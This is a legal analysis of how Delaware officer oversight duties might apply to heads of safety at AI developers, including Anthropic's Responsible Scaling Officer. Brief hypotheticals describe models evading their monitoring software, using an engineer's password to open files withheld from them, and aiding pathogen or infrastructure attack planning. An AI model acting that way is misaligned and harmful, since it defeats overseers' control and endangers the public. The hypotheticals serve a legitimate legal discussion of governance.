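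William Chandler and Leo Strine, the Chancery judges who promoted the statute after the Enron scandal, suggested including chief technology officers and executive vice presidents, but the legislature chose a shorter list. The Delaware Court of Chancery enforced these limits in 2007, when it dismissed six defendants from a suit over backdated stock options at the chip maker Maxim but kept Carl Jasper, who had been the chief financial officer.

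The statute applies to anyone who holds a listed post, even if they live abroad. In *Hazout v. Tsang Mun Ting* (2016), the Delaware Supreme Court applied it to a Canadian resident who was president and chief executive of a Delaware company based in Canada.

Executives outside the list still owe whatever duties their jobs carry, and a plaintiff can sue them where they live. Altigen was already litigating against Day in Utah but missed the deadline for adding the claim there. It could also have prevented the problem through an employment agreement, which, as Laster pointed out, can include the executive's consent to count as an officer under the statute or a promise to accept suit in Delaware. An AI developer could make its head of safety subject to suit in Delaware by adding one such sentence to the employment contract.

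Stockholders cannot write that sentence themselves. The company's charter may also require them to bring derivative suits in the Court of Chancery, which lacks jurisdiction over the executive. Many such charters make an exception for that situation, but a plaintiff would have to check the wording before suing.

### Duties of employees who are not officers

A head of safety who is not an officer still owes the company good faith, loyalty and fair dealing, because employees are agents of their employer and, as Laster wrote in *Altigen*, all agents are fiduciaries. Such an employee must also pass on important information about the work. Duane Morris' *Clarity at Last?* (2023) lists this duty among Laster's grounds in the McDonald's case.

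The law is not quite as uniform as Laster suggests. Some Chancery decisions say that being an agent does not by itself create fiduciary duties. Laster thinks they are wrong and traces them to a misreading of a 1949 case about a building contractor's lien. The *Restatement of Employment Law*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, limits the general duty of loyalty to employees in positions of trust and confidence. A head of safety who sees confidential test results on unreleased models would almost certainly hold such a position, so the disagreement matters more for junior staff.

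An agent's duties cover only part of what oversight requires. An employee who learns that a model has helped testers design a pathogen must tell a superior, just as an officer must. But agency law does not clearly require that employee to build a system for discovering such dangers, unless that is part of the job the company hired them to do, as it is for many heads of safety.

The required level of fault may also differ. An oversight claim against an officer requires bad faith, but agency law can hold an employee liable for less. An employee who carelessly failed to pass on a warning might therefore, in theory, have a weaker defence than an officer who did the same. Courts would probably resist that result because it would punish people for being junior. Companies also have little reason to test it, because they usually dismiss careless employees instead of suing them.

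### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Of the five developers considered here, Anthropic gives one safety post the clearest authority. The July 2026 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, makes "a designated member of staff", the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and makes sure the work has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of possible violations of the policy.

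Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it together and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect most of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers other developers' models already pose.

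Although the phrase "member of staff" suggests an employee, these powers suggest an officer, because few employees share the final say over the company's main products with the chief executive. If Anthropic's board formally adopted the policy, a plaintiff could also argue that the board had created an office and defined its duties by resolution, as section 142 allows. The company could reply that assigning a task to a staff member in a policy does not appoint that person to an office. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

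The question is easier for the current holder, Jared Kaplan. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that he would take over the post, and NeuronFeed's *Jared Kaplan*, an undated profile, still lists him in it, though the evidence that he held it in late 2026 is thin. Kaplan is also a co-founder and the chief science officer. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), he guides the long-term research agenda and helps oversee the development of the company's models. Someone of that rank probably holds a formal office, in which case the safety post would add to an existing officer's responsibilities.

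Being a founder does not make Kaplan an officer, and he was not a director in early 2026. But he has unusual influence as a stockholder. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) lists him among seven founders who, through Founder LLC, will direct 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters once Anthropic's shares are listed. Any four of them can decide how to cast it. Members of a controlling group can owe separate fiduciary duties, but Kaplan cannot control the vote alone, and an oversight claim against him would still depend on his job.

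Anthropic filed its stock-market registration statement on 26 October 2026. Federal rules require companies to disclose their executive officers, who include vice presidents in charge of a principal function and anyone else who makes policy for the company. If the filing named Kaplan as an executive officer, that would be good evidence, though not proof, that he is also an officer under Delaware law. Press coverage does not settle whether it names him as one. Mint's *IPO* (2026) reports that he owns 242.4 million shares, but the filing also discloses the holdings of Christopher Olah, whom Mint describes as a member of the technical staff, so appearing in the ownership figures does not show that someone is an executive.

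Pay matters for jurisdiction because section 3114(b) covers people whom a company's filing identifies as among its most highly compensated executive officers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives 2025 compensation for chief executive Dario Amodei ($17.96 million), president Daniela Amodei ($16.41 million) and chief financial officer Krishna Rao ($720,250). If the filing identifies nobody else in that group, section 3114(b) does not reach Kaplan through his pay, and his title does not bring him within it either. Unless he has signed a consent, stockholders may not be able to sue him easily in Delaware, even though he has perhaps the strongest claim of any AI safety executive to be an officer. That could change if a later filing names him.

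Anthropic's other prominent safety post is less likely to count as an office. Jan Leike, who formerly co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, leads alignment science, which is research into keeping AI systems under human control. Observer includes him among the company's notable executives, but that has no legal weight. His published role is to direct research, with no formal say over releases.

The board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. As directors, they owe a duty of oversight whether or not they count as officers. Their committee is also an obvious place for the Responsible Scaling Officer to report bad news.

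### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI has a head of preparedness, whose team assesses whether new models could cause severe harm. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the post, which is in its safety systems group. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designated decided on releases, and a board committee oversaw the process. Under that arrangement, the head of preparedness supplies evidence, and more senior people make the decision. Scandinaro is not a founder, and his title alone does not show that the board appointed him to an office.

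Google DeepMind's safety framework assigned decisions about serious risks to councils, not to one safety officer. In 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, led its AGI Safety Council, which considers the risks of very capable systems, and Anca Dragan ran the research group for AI safety and alignment. Alphabet, the parent company, has listed only a few executive officers in its annual filings. Neither Legg nor Dragan has been among them, though either could still be an officer of a subsidiary.

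Meta's February 2025 framework left the decision to release a model to a leadership team and named no single safety executive. Members of that team may well be officers, but that would be because of their other jobs. xAI's August 2025 framework provided for "risk owners" to handle particular dangers. Being a risk owner is probably a task that an employee takes on rather than a separate office, although the term suggests personal accountability.

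A stockholder suing over a neglected danger at one of these companies might find no officer mainly responsible for AI safety, which would make the chief executive the more obvious defendant. This creates an awkward incentive for developers to spread authority over releases across a committee, because giving a safety executive real authority over them exposes that person to more legal risk.

### Whose law applies

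Because an officer's duties follow the company's place of incorporation, the same safety post can carry different duties at different developers. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to a draft of its prospectus reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). OpenAI's business took the same form in October 2025, when it became OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests against a wider public benefit. In most other respects it is an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its officers should owe the usual duty of oversight. Meta Platforms was an ordinary Delaware corporation at the start of 2026.

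Safety executives at Google DeepMind are harder to classify because its staff work for more than one legal entity. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, but its subsidiary Google LLC is a Delaware limited liability company, whose owners can agree to reduce or remove fiduciary duties. A safety executive at Google LLC might therefore owe fewer fiduciary duties than a corporate officer.

However, that executive could be easier to sue in Delaware. In *In re P3 Health Group Holdings, LLC* (2022), the Court of Chancery accepted jurisdiction over the chief legal officer of a limited liability company because the complaint supported an inference that the officer had materially participated in managing it. A head of safety could meet that test without holding any of the posts listed for corporations.

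DeepMind's original company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is English, so the Companies Act 2006 sets out the duties its directors owe it. Managers who are not directors owe mainly what their employment contracts require, though some senior managers also owe fiduciary duties. The McDonald's holding would bind one of the company's London safety executives only if that person was also an officer of a Delaware corporation in the group.

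xAI began as a Nevada corporation, and SpaceX, a Texas corporation, bought it in February 2026. Which state's law applies depends on which company the executive serves. Nevada generally makes officers personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Texas adopted similar protection in 2025 for officers of listed companies. A court in either state could look at the McDonald's opinion for guidance but would not have to follow it.

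The place-of-incorporation rule covers a company's dealings with its directors, officers and stockholders, so it fits ordinary employees less well. A court deciding what a non-officer safety researcher in San Francisco owes the company would more likely look to the employment contract or the law of the place of work.

No court has ruled on any of the posts below, so every entry in the middle column is an inference from the appointment rules and each post's authority.

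| Post | Officer? (inference) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chief safety or risk officer whom a Delaware corporation's board appoints by resolution | Likely | Formal appointment under section 142, although the post is not on the jurisdiction list |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, if Jared Kaplan holds the post | Likely | He is also chief science officer and shares final approval with the chief executive; his formal appointment as an officer is itself an inference |
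| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, if another staff member holds the post | Doubtful | Wide authority over releases, but the policy describes a member of staff |
| OpenAI's head of preparedness | Doubtful | Senior post, but under the 2025 framework others decided on releases |
| Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist | Doubtful | Co-founder who led a safety council; the answer depends on which company appointed him and to what |
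| Member of Meta's leadership team for model releases | Doubtful | May be an officer because of another job; the 2025 framework created no safety office |
| Anthropic's alignment science lead | Probably not | Directs research and has no published authority over releases |
| Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment | Probably not | Runs a research group; Alphabet has not listed the holder as an executive officer |
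| xAI "risk owner" | Probably not | Appears to be a task and not an office, and Nevada or Texas law would apply in any case |

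## What the duty asks of an officer within an area of responsibility

Directors must oversee the whole company, while an officer usually answers only for the part he or she runs. Within that area, the officer must make a good-faith effort to learn of serious problems, recognise warnings, report them upward and fix the problems he or she can.

### How far the area extends

The board's duty covers the whole company because Delaware's statute gives the board authority over all of it. Laster reasoned in the McDonald's opinion that officers with narrower authority owe a narrower duty. The chief financial officer has to make a good-faith effort to set up information systems for finance, and the chief legal officer has to do the same for legal matters, but the head of sales and marketing isn't responsible for either. The chief executive and the chief compliance officer will probably have to oversee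 the whole company, because their work extends to every department.

Laster did not discuss safety or risk officers. A chief risk officer who handles risks across the company probably has as wide an area as the compliance chief. A head of safety has a smaller one, and its limits depend more on company documents than on the title, because the board can tailor each officer's responsibilities. If a board resolution puts the head of safety in charge of testing new models before release, a danger that appears in testing is plainly that officer's concern, but one that customers discover six months later may not be. The later danger is also the officer's concern if the company's safety framework adds monitoring released models to the officer's duties.

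A narrow job description limits the systems an officer has to set up, but it is less of an excuse for ignoring warnings the officer receives. Laster wrote that an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it as "not in my area". He was more tentative about other serious warnings, writing that a "particularly egregious red flag" might require any officer to say something. Neither remark affected the result, because harassment complaints belonged to Fairhurst's own department. Outside their own areas, officers only have to report what they learn. A finance chief who discovers that a colleague is deceiving a regulator about a model must tell someone with authority over the matter, but does not have to take over the safety department.

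The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that the American Bar Association drafts for state legislatures, makes a similar distinction. New Hampshire enacted the model section on officers as *Standards of Conduct for Officers* in its Business Corporation Act, and Iowa's *Standards of conduct for officers* impose the same duty to inform. New Hampshire's version requires officers to pass on material information within their own functions. A separate clause requires them to report any actual or probable material violation of law involving the company, whether or not it falls within those functions.

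*Tentative Draft No 1* (2022), a draft summary of American corporate governance law, notes that Delaware leaves these duties entirely to judges. A Delaware judge could find the model act persuasive but would not have to follow it.

These exceptions may cover less at an AI developer than they appear to, because much of what worries safety staff breaks no law. A finance chief who hears that a model can help a novice make a pathogen has learned of a danger that may not involve a crime. Only Laster's tentative exception for egregious warnings would then require that officer to report it.

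### Setting up an information system

Laster did not list what an officer's information system should contain. He did quote the legal scholar Paul McGreal, who suggested that a court could find a breach if a chief compliance officer utterly failed to take steps towards any one of six things: risk assessment, policies, training, monitoring, auditing or discipline.

That would be stricter than the usual rule for directors, who are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system. Laster quoted the suggestion without adopting it. If a court adopted it and extended it to safety, a head of safety who tested models carefully before release could still be liable for knowingly making no arrangement to learn of accidents afterwards. Under the directors' rule, the same person could cite the testing as evidence of a good-faith effort.

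A system is of little use if the officer ignores what it produces. Laster gave the example of Raj Rai, the chief executive of the drug maker Akorn, who chaired a quality oversight committee and received reports on quality problems but never read them. This came out in a 2018 lawsuit over a failed merger, so the court did not decide whether Rai had breached a duty. Laster nevertheless read the decision as implying that Rai had.

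Officers do not have to check everything themselves. A head of safety cannot read every test transcript, and Allen's reading of *Allis-Chalmers* lets senior officers assume that employees are honest until the officers have grounds for suspicion. The New Hampshire Business Corporation Act goes further and entitles officers to rely on employees whom they reasonably believe to be reliable and competent. Delaware has no equivalent provision for officers, but a judge there would probably treat honest reliance on a competent test team as good faith.

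### Recognising a red flag

Laster took his definition of a red flag from agency law. For an officer, a red flag is information that is material to the officer's duties, or that a senior officer or the board would want.

He used narrower wording elsewhere in the opinion. In his introduction, he describes red flags as signs that the company is going to suffer harm, and a plaintiff who sues over them must plead that the officer knew of "evidence of corporate misconduct". The harassment complaints at McDonald's fit all of these descriptions, so the differences did not matter in that case.

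The differences in wording could matter a great deal to a safety executive. Suppose a test shows that an unreleased model can evade the software that monitors it. The result is material to the head of safety's job and may point to future harm, but nobody has done anything wrong. Misconduct might begin only if the company released the model in breach of the law or its own policy. A defendant would therefore rely on the narrowest wording. The wider definition makes more sense for the duty to report, because a board needs to hear about dangers before anyone misbehaves. But a plaintiff seeking damages may have to meet the narrower one.

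Whether something is a red flag also depends on who receives it. The complaints and walkout that should have alarmed Fairhurst might have meant much less to an officer in charge of purchasing. A test result that means nothing to an AI developer's treasurer could be an obvious warning to its head of safety, who would have difficulty claiming that it was too technical to understand.

Safety teams look for alarming behaviour, so they find it all the time. A head of safety who forwarded every finding would bury the few that mattered. Laster's definition helps to sort them because it depends partly on what a superior or the board would want to know. They would want to hear about a result that crosses a threshold in the company's safety framework, since the company adopted the threshold to act on such results, but probably not about a familiar weakness that has been reported before and that existing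 safeguards handle.

### Reporting and responding

An officer who sees a red flag has to look into it. Laster thought that after the complaints, Fairhurst should have tried to find out whether something was seriously wrong, and then either addressed the problem or reported it to the chief executive and the directors.

The opinion is less clear about whether an officer who fixes a problem must also report it. In one passage Laster wrote that officers must "address or report upward", which suggests that either is enough. In another he described the job as identifying red flags, reporting them and addressing those within the officer's area, which suggests that the officer must do both. The sensible reading is that the duty to report depends on how much the problem matters to people higher up. A head of safety who corrects a faulty test before anyone relies on it need not tell the board. If the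 company has already released a model on the strength of that test, the head of safety must also report the problem, because the chief executive and perhaps the board have to decide what to do.

The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, requires an agent to make a "reasonable effort" to pass on the facts, and Laster followed it on this point. An agent does not have to disclose facts if that would violate a superior duty to someone else. For example, a safety executive who learned a rival's secrets in an earlier job would not have to share them with the new employer.

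### Why the board's reliance makes silence matter

O'Hare (2019) observes that when investors ask where the board was after a corporate scandal, the board usually replies that it did not know. She thought it strange that officers might have no legal duty to tell directors what they needed to know. The McDonald's decision makes it hard to argue that officers have no such duty, although a board that did not know still has a good defense if sued.

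Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Suppose the head of safety tells the board every quarter that testing is going well but leaves out that half the tests no longer run. If a dangerous model then causes a loss, directors who had no reason to doubt the reports have a defence, but the officer who misled them does not.

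Laster expected courts to reach different results for officers and directors in such cases. If a board were liable for poor oversight of an area, the officers responsible for that area probably would be too. But an officer could be liable when the board was not, for example if the directors had told the officer to set up an oversight system and reasonably believed it existed. The directors could then have the company sue the officer.

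An honest report changes the directors' position as well as the officer's. Once the directors read that half the tests no longer run, they cannot in good faith rely on last quarter's reassurance, and they must respond to the red flag themselves. Officers often hesitate to send a board bad news, but under this rule withholding it usually carries more legal risk than reporting it.

### A warning that falls between two officers

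Suppose a model under test at an AI developer uses an engineer's password to open files its testers meant to keep from it. The head of security considers this a model behavior problem and leaves it to the head of safety, who blames careless handling of passwords and leaves it to security, so nobody investigates.

No Delaware court has decided a case like this, but both officers probably had a duty to respond. The incident was material to each of their jobs, and nothing in the McDonald's opinion suggests that only one officer can be responsible for a problem. The head of safety would probably have responded in good faith by sending the records to security and getting confirmation that security was investigating. Sending them and hearing nothing back would have been riskier. Laster wrote about reporting upward, and the two officers are of equal rank, so the next step would be to tell the executive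 they both report to.

The gap between the two departments is a separate failure. It is not clear that either officer had to build a system that covered the other's work. The chief executive, whose area includes both departments, more likely had that duty.

### A superior who is part of the problem

Fairhurst's superior was Easterbrook, who had allegedly helped create the party atmosphere at headquarters. A report only to Easterbrook would have been of little use to the company, because he had his own reasons to keep the matter quiet.

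The AIG decision is the best Delaware authority on what an officer should do when the chief executive may be involved in the wrongdoing. The chief executive had allegedly taken part in the fraud, so the two executives who kept quiet should have reported it to the independent directors, including the audit committee. Because both executives also sat on the board, the case does not settle what an officer without a board seat must do. Agency law suggests the same answer for such an officer, because an officer owes the duty to the company, not to the chief executive. If a chief executive ordered a head of safety to hide a failed test from the board, reporting the failure back to that chief executive would not be a reasonable effort to inform the company.

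Officers in that position may fear for their jobs. In *Hampshire*, Strine considered how much that fear should count against them. The board of Hampshire, a clothing company, had let its chief executive fall more than ten years behind with his expense claims, then asked two of his subordinates to process them. The company later sued the subordinates, arguing that they had approved improper claims because they depended on the chief executive's goodwill. Strine thought it would be "outrageously unfair" to make subordinates prove their loyalty whenever their boss's interests were at stake.

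Strine looked at what the two men had done and why. One of them had struck out tens of thousands of dollars in claims and taken his doubts to the chief financial officer. The company argued that he should also have told the audit committee how poor the records were, but Strine rejected this because the committee already knew.

That ruling came after a trial, when the judge could weigh the evidence. Dependence on a superior can count more against an officer at an earlier stage. In *Gantler*, it helped the claim against the treasurer of First Niles survive a motion to dismiss.

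### An officer whom the chief executive overrules

Suppose a head of safety tells the chief executive that a model has failed an important test and recommends delaying its release. The chief executive reads the results, disagrees about how serious they are and releases the model anyway.

If the release is legal and the decision belongs to the chief executive, the report probably satisfies the officer's duty. The phrase "address or report upward" supports this reading. So does the *Restatement*, which says an agent satisfies the duty to inform by making a reasonable effort to provide the information. An agent must also normally follow lawful instructions, and a plaintiff would struggle to show that an officer who recommended a delay had consciously ignored the danger.

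No Delaware court has squarely decided when an overruled officer must go past the chief executive to the board. The federal appeals court in *Tower Air* came close, but it left open whether failing to tell the directors would alone be enough for a claim, because the officers had allegedly also done nothing about the faulty maintenance.

An officer would have the strongest reasons to go to the board in these situations:

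- The release would break the law. A chief executive has no authority to approve that, and Laster noted that fiduciaries can face a separate claim for consciously causing the company to violate the law. An officer who calls a release illegal and then helps to carry it out has created evidence of his or her own knowledge.
- The chief executive is hiding the problem from the directors or has a personal interest in it, as in the AIG case.
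- The board has asked to hear about such problems directly, whether through a resolution, a committee's rules or the company's safety framework.

Outside these situations, the officer has to judge whether the directors would want to know about a disagreement that the chief executive has honestly resolved. They almost certainly would if it concerned a release that could injure many people or ruin the company. Federal securities rules require a listed company's lawyer who reports evidence of a serious violation to the chief legal officer and gets no adequate response to take the evidence to the board or one of its committees. No similar general rule covers a head of safety.

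If the board hears the warning and lawfully decides to go ahead, the officer has nobody left to tell inside the company. Whistleblower statutes govern the decision whether to go to a regulator. The officer should still report to the board any new evidence that makes the danger look worse, because the board decided without it.

An overruled officer also needs proof of having spoken up. Laster held it against Fairhurst that there was no record of an early report to the directors. An informal spoken warning could satisfy the duty, but the officer might be unable to prove it years later, so a short memorandum that reaches the board's files is much safer.

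Resigning generally ends an officer's responsibility for later decisions but does not undo an earlier breach. Fairhurst, for example, had already left McDonald's when stockholders added him to their lawsuit. An officer who leaves without reporting a known danger may also make things worse, because the company loses both the information and the person who understood it.

Strine raised a similar concern at a 2013 hearing about Puda Coal, whose chairman had allegedly taken its main asset for himself. The independent directors resigned after learning of this. Strine let the claims against them go forward, saying that simply quitting might itself be a breach. Directors have more power than an officer to make the company act, so the remark applies less strongly to a head of safety. The McDonald's opinion does not require an officer to resign after losing an argument about a lawful decision.

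### Responsibility without authority or a budget

A company might publicly appoint a head of safety but give that person only two staff, no computing budget and no say over releases. If the company then releases a dangerous model, it may be tempted to blame the head of safety.

An officer's duty should reflect the authority that came with the job. Laster cited the legal scholar Nadelle Grossman, who argued that officers should have to oversee only matters within their "scope of authority". A head of safety who lacks the authority to stop a release has not breached the duty by failing to stop it. The federal sentencing guidelines also make the company, not the person who runs compliance, responsible for providing adequate resources.

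The accountant in Strine's expense-claims decision had reviewed thirteen years of claims largely by himself while doing the rest of his job. The company then paid eighteen consultants to spend thousands of hours looking for his mistakes. Strine refused to judge the accountant by what they had found. He thought a court should consider the time pressure on employees and their need to decide what deserves attention. A judge might be less forgiving of an officer who missed a danger to life, but an honest effort with too few resources would still be evidence of good faith.

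A small budget does not excuse an officer's silence, because writing to the board requires no budget. The board would want to know about the shortage too, so the officer should report which tests the team cannot run and what those tests would cost. Directors who refuse the money after reading that report will find it harder to claim later that they relied in good faith on the safety department.

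## Bad faith: the fault a plaintiff must show

A plaintiff has to show that the officer acted in bad faith, meaning the officer knew what the duty required and consciously failed to do it. Overseeing a department badly is not enough to make an officer liable. Officers seldom admit to bad faith, so judges infer it from what the officer knew, what the officer did next and how long any inaction lasted.

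### Mistake, negligence, gross negligence and bad faith

Suppose the head of safety at an AI developer receives a report that a new model helped a tester plan an attack on a water system. The law would treat these responses differently:

- The head of safety asks experts to study the result, and they wrongly conclude that the plan would have failed. This is an honest misjudgment, which the business judgment rule protects.
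- The head of safety skims the report and misses the important page. This is negligence, a failure to take ordinary care, and it is normally too little for damages against a corporate officer.
- The head of safety sees that the result could be serious but approves the release without having anyone check it. This may be gross negligence, which breaches the duty of care.
- The head of safety knows that the job requires an investigation, and shelves the report because investigating would delay the release. This is bad faith.

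Gross negligence and bad faith are hard to tell apart. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, described gross negligence as conduct akin to recklessness, which Delaware's statute defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In an oversight case, bad faith means consciously disregarding a duty. An officer who takes a reckless gamble while sincerely believing that it serves the company can be grossly negligent without acting in bad faith. But if the danger is grave and plainly part of the officer's job, a judge will find it hard to believe that the officer did not know they were neglecting a duty.

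A plaintiff does not have to prove that the officer acted out of greed. McCormick (2026), in *Los Angeles City Employees' Retirement System v. Sanford*, cited several decisions in which judges held that the reason for disloyalty is irrelevant. One judge wrote that the motive could be "venal, familial, collegial, or nihilistic". A head of safety who hides a failed test to spare a colleague is therefore as disloyal as one who hides it to protect a bonus. McCormick also quoted an older description of bad faith as acting with "furtive design or ill will", but an oversight claim does not require hostility towards the company.

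### Why gross negligence is not enough

Judges developed the bad-faith requirement in cases about directors. In his March 2023 opinion on the McDonald's directors, Laster wrote that carelessness as well as disloyalty was a possible basis for liability under *Allis-Chalmers*, and under some of Allen's wording in *Caremark*. But Caremark's charter already protected its directors from damages for carelessness, so their liability for it was only theoretical. In 2003 Strine, then a Chancery judge, held that directors were liable for poor oversight only if they had acted in bad faith, and the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his standard in *Stone*.

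This history explains the rule for directors better than the rule for officers. While Fairhurst worked at McDonald's, no Delaware charter could exempt an officer from damages for gross negligence. In January 2023, Laster nevertheless required plaintiffs to show bad faith in oversight claims against officers, on the policy grounds that had long protected directors. Those grounds are good reasons to limit liability in general, but they do not explain why a grossly negligent officer should defeat an oversight claim and yet lose a duty-of-care claim over the same conduct.

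The company may therefore have two claims over one failure, so the bad-faith requirement alone protects an officer less than it seems to. If a head of safety fails to pass on a test result through recklessness but not bad faith, the company would lose the oversight claim but could still sue for breach of the duty of care, unless its charter rules that out.

### What the complaint has to allege

Besides knowledge and conscious inaction, a plaintiff with a red-flags claim must plead a failure serious enough to suggest bad faith. In the March opinion, Laster wrote that the failure must be "sufficiently sustained, systematic, or striking". Ignoring complaints for two years could count as sustained. He suggested that a board's failure to investigate after a devastating plane crash would be striking, even if the crash was the only warning.

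Will (2023), in *Segway Inc. v. Cai*, dismissed a complaint that alleged very little to suggest bad faith. Judy Cai joined Segway, which makes personal transportation devices, as vice president of finance in 2015 and became president in 2018. Sales fell, customers' unpaid invoices mounted, and in 2020 the company closed its headquarters and ended her employment. When staff merged Segway's accounts into the accounts of its parent group, Ninebot, they found more than $5 million in customer debts that had not been properly recorded. Segway sued Cai, alleging that she "knew or should have known" about problems with some customers and had neither dealt with them nor told the board.

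An officer who should have known something but didn't has been negligent at most, so Will first assumed that Segway was suing Cai over negligence. Segway's lawyers insisted that it was an oversight claim and gave up any claim for breach of the duty of care, which Will thought would also have failed. She found no facts suggesting that Cai had acted in bad faith, or that there was anything for Cai to ignore in bad faith. Falling sales, rising receivables and unspecified "issues" with unnamed customers are everyday business problems. The unrecorded debts might have suggested something worse, but Segway did not allege that Cai had overlooked fraud or improper accounting.

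Will rejected the idea that officers are easier to sue than directors, noting that Laster had expressly required plaintiffs to show bad faith by officers too. *Segway* is the clearest ruling on the point since the McDonald's decision, because the company itself sued, and it sued the defendant only as an officer. The court therefore did not have to consider demand futility, which has ended several stockholder suits before a judge looked closely at what the officers did.

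Judges differ in how readily they infer that a defendant knew of a warning. Laster inferred Fairhurst's knowledge largely from his job. Boeing's directors had read annual compliance reports stating that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sent the company letters of investigation and notices of formal action, but Zurn would not infer from this that they knew what the notices were about. An officer who handled the FAA's correspondence would have found it much harder to deny that knowledge.

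Missing records do not always help the defendant either. In *Sanford*, the directors of the real-estate brokerage eXp pointed out that no board minutes from 2020 mentioned allegations of sexual assault. McCormick still thought it reasonable to infer that the directors had heard of the allegations. They had gone viral online, an executive on the board had received a detailed memorandum about them, and another director said she had raised the issue herself.

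Lawyers often argue over whether the neglected danger was "mission critical", a phrase from *Marchand*, a case about contaminated ice cream. Laster noted that the Delaware Supreme Court had used the phrase only once, when it applied the law on information systems to food safety. A red-flags claim does not require a mission-critical risk, though a judge will more readily infer bad faith when a defendant ignores a warning about such a risk.

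The importance of the risk matters more in an information-systems claim. Making no effort to monitor a company's central compliance risks supports an inference of bad faith, but courts will usually protect an honest decision to spend less on monitoring other risks. The safety of an AI developer's main models is plainly central to its business, but whether it is also a compliance risk depends on which laws and regulations apply.

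### Responding to the warning

The nine McDonald's directors could not credibly claim ignorance. By the end of 2018, a senator had written to the company, and the directors knew about the second round of complaints, the strike and the harassment by Fairhurst himself, which Laster called "the most vibrant of red flags".

He dismissed the claim against them because they had responded. During 2019 they worked with management on the new policy and training. The company hired outside consultants, assessed its workplace culture and took advice from the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network, a group that works against sexual violence.

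The directors let Fairhurst keep his job and later ended Easterbrook's employment without cause, which let him keep millions of dollars in pay. The plaintiffs argued that the directors had avoided a fight with Easterbrook because it might have exposed their own failures. Laster thought that reasonable people could disagree with both decisions but that the business judgment rule protected them. To show bad faith, a plaintiff must plead more than a "weak, inadequate, or even grossly negligent" response.

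Fairhurst worked on the same reforms, but the oversight claim against him had survived in January 2023. The main difference was timing. The directors acted soon after the 2018 warnings, while Fairhurst had presumably known of the problem since October 2016, and there was no record that he told them before June 2019. An officer who has consciously ignored a danger for two years can still limit the harm by acting, but acting late does not undo the earlier breach.

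Other boards have defeated red-flags claims by acting promptly. McCormick cited the camera maker GoPro, which recalled a defective product days after videos of the defect appeared online. Directors in another case resolved unlawful billing practices within months of learning about a whistleblower's suit. The board of the credit bureau TransUnion began complying with a regulator's order almost at once, took legal advice and tracked the remaining work. None of these decisions sets a deadline. An AI developer might need months to fix a dangerous behaviour in a model, but its head of safety would have a good defence if work began promptly and the board received regular updates.

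### Boeing and the routine report

After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, stockholders brought an oversight suit against Boeing's directors. The settlement brought the company $237.5 million and a new board committee on aerospace safety. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off another 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. Factory workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets, and had neither put the bolts back nor recorded removing them.

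Stockholders sued again, this time naming twenty-five current and former directors and officers. Their complaint included ninety-five pages of extracts from board and committee reports about inexperienced workers, faulty parts, debris left in aircraft and poor record-keeping. The stockholders argued that nearly all of these were red flags.

Zurn, a Delaware Supreme Court justice sitting in the Court of Chancery for the case, dismissed the suit in August 2026. She thought the plaintiffs' theory would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. The board discussed safety at every meeting, and the safety committee met at least twenty-three times between January 2022 and July 2024. Many of the reports described ordinary difficulties of building aircraft, such as a shortage of experienced workers after the pandemic, and others described problems unrelated to the door plug. A red flag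 has to point to misconduct similar to what later harmed the company, so a warning about debris did not help the plaintiffs sue over missing bolts.

The hardest reports to explain away were about "stamping", in which employees certify that work meets the requirements. In 2023 management told the audit committee that improper stamping had held steady since 2021 and that its efforts had "not yet" produced meaningful improvement. A plaintiff could argue that the board knew about a persistent breach of the rules and tolerated it. Zurn instead saw a problem that management was trying to solve through training, simpler instructions and better tracking, and she found no need for the board to step in.

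Her reading fits the rule that a failed effort is not bad faith, but it also allows a known compliance problem to continue for years, provided someone keeps working on it. An AI developer's head of safety could use the same defence if tests kept finding a weakness in successive models, as long as the reports to the board were honest and the attempts to fix it were genuine.

The plaintiffs also accused the board of approving production schedules that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They modelled this claim on a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy, whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine-safety laws to cut costs. Zurn found the cases were not comparable, because the plaintiffs did not claim that Boeing's schedules themselves were illegal, and the company had sometimes postponed production increases in response to defects or regulators' orders. A demanding release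 schedule at an AI developer would probably not show bad faith either, unless managers knew that meeting it meant breaking the law.

Thirteen of the defendants were sued as officers. One was Michael Delaney, formerly Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, which makes the case an unusually close parallel to a suit against a head of AI safety. But Zurn did not decide whether he or any other officer had acted in bad faith. She found no substantial likelihood that the directors were liable, so the board could decide whether Boeing should sue, and that ended the claims against the officers.

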